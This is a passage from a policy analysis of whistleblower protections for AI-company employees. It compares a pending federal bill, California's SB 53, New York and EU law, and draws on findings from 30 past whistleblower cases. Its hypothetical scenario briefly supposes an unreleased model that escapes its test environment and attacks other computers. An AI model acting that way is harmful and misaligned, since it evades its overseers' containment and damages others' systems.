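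Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, they could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

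Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. Co-author Koch runs AIWI, which campaigns for such laws, but readers can check most of the criticisms against the bill's text.

- The bill would help employees fight a secrecy agreement once they had spoken, but would not penalise a company merely for imposing one, as Rule 21F-17 does. A report by the US Government Accountability Office found that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that they are.
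- It would protect only people whom a company pays. Unpaid academics and volunteers who test models could still lose their access after finding something embarrassing.
- It does not mention equity. A court might treat the cancellation of vested shares as retaliation, or might decide that the value of a private company's shares is too speculative.

The bill may not cover lost equity, which could make its remedies much less valuable. A researcher with a salary of $300,000 who was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in double back pay, less than a third of the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Adding one sentence to the bill to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation would make clear that it is covered.

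Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill may fail to protect evaluators under contract and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would matter because many of the duties that a frontier AI company could break are in a state law, SB 53.

The bill has made little progress since its introduction on 15 May 2025. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Congress had not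 settled the defence bill by mid-November either.

If neither bill passes with these protections before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances. A federal law could also weaken state regulation of AI. A House draft described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on developing models.

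### One researcher under each law

Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier AI company believes an unreleased model is dangerous because it has repeatedly escaped its test environment and attacked other computers. The company has followed its safety framework and broken no rule, and managers have decided to continue. The researcher wants to tell a regulator and, if nothing happens, the press.

| Law | Does it protect the report to a regulator? | Does it protect the later report to the press? |
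|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | Probably not, unless the company has also misled investors | No |
| California's general law | No, because there is no violation | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes the danger meets the threshold and tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| New York's section 740 | Yes, normally after trying to alert a supervisor | No |
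| EU directive and AI Act | Doubtful, because there is no clear breach | Only if the report concerns a breach and the conditions for going public are met |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes the company has failed to respond properly | No |

The researcher's protection in Europe is also uncertain because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the scope of that exemption is disputed. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, so a grave danger in a model already on sale could itself be evidence of a breach.

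Under SB 53, a researcher who warns of a cyberattack has a good claim to protection if they reasonably expect it to cause $2 billion in property damage, but not if they expect $500 million. Nobody can estimate the damage from an unreleased model that precisely, so a cautious employee might stay silent about a danger the law was meant to cover.

Speaking to the press could also weaken the protection for the earlier report to the regulator. If the company dismissed the researcher after a newspaper article, it could argue that it would have dismissed anyone who leaked confidential information. SB 53 would require the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but the article might provide much of that evidence.

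Legal protection also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass the researcher's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it gives no official the power to stop a company from using a model lawfully, so the company might still release it.

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Evidence from other industries shows why employees might not rely on legal protection alone. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The paper records 58 details of each case, including what encouraged or discouraged the whistleblower.

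At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of them, and reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. Four people received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one outside it, which suggests that internal channels often failed to satisfy them.

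These figures probably do not represent whistleblowers in general. The lists contain famous cases in which somebody spoke up and succeeded, so they leave out people who stayed silent and those whose managers quietly fixed the problem. Retaliation may also make a case famous, which would make retaliation more common in the sample than among whistleblowers overall. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but someone who stays anonymous is less likely to appear on a public list.

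Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would accept anonymous reports, protect people's identities and advise employees who are unsure whether they have enough evidence. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violent threats, and enough staff to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 financial year, and critics say its whistleblower team has 30 to 50 people, which works out to roughly 500 to 830 submissions per employee.

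Their most contentious proposal is to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The commission pays 10 to 30 per cent, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI may need a higher rate because employees could be giving up very lucrative careers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. If California paid 30 per cent, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation of SB 53. At that rate, a penalty would have to reach about $6.7 million to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk.

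Rewards also would not solve the problem in the letter's sixth premise, because if a danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to share with the employee who reports it. Paying people to report lawful dangers would require a separate fund and a way to value a warning, perhaps before anyone knew whether it was right.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that employees' reports will expose trade secrets. To limit that risk, SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. These rules protect commercial secrets well, but they are less adequate for material such as model weights or instructions for making a weapon, which could do great harm if hackers stole them from a government office. An employee can often reduce that danger by describing a test result without handing over the model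 or the instructions, and the office should be able to inspect sensitive material on the company's premises.

False alarms are another concern, especially in an industry where many employees are anxious. Requiring employees to have reasonable grounds and identify a specific danger should filter out reports based only on general fear. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than the number that lead to a penalty, since a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. But investigations take time, and a small office could miss an urgent report among thousands of weak ones. This is a better reason to hire enough investigators than to leave employees unprotected.

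An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work might also report a danger so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof makes this tactic more tempting, because a company with a sound reason but poor records could lose. The law still allows a company to discipline staff for unrelated conduct, even after a court has temporarily barred retaliation. A company that documents performance problems as they arise has a reasonable defence. A report from someone with a grudge may still be true, as the 30 cases suggest, so investigators should judge the evidence separately from the motive.

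These replies are much weaker as arguments for disclosure to the press, which helps explain why American lawmakers have moved closer to the letter's second principle than to its fourth. The table compares all four principles with company policy and the law as of December 2026.

| Principle in the letter | Company policy | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risk, and no punishment through vested equity | OpenAI released former staff from one-sided agreements and promised not to cancel vested equity; Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement terms in 2024; Meta was enforcing such an agreement in 2026 | SB 53 forbids contracts that block protected reports, but not contracts that forbid public criticism; the federal bill does not mention equity |
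| An anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels; neither is known to reach all three recipients | SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to inform directors; employees can report separately to the attorney general; no US law adds an independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Some current staff criticise the industry under their own names; confidentiality duties remain | SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to authorities and managers, not public criticism |
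| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other processes fail | No frontier AI company is known to have promised this | Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides it; the EU directive does in limited cases that involve a breach of law |
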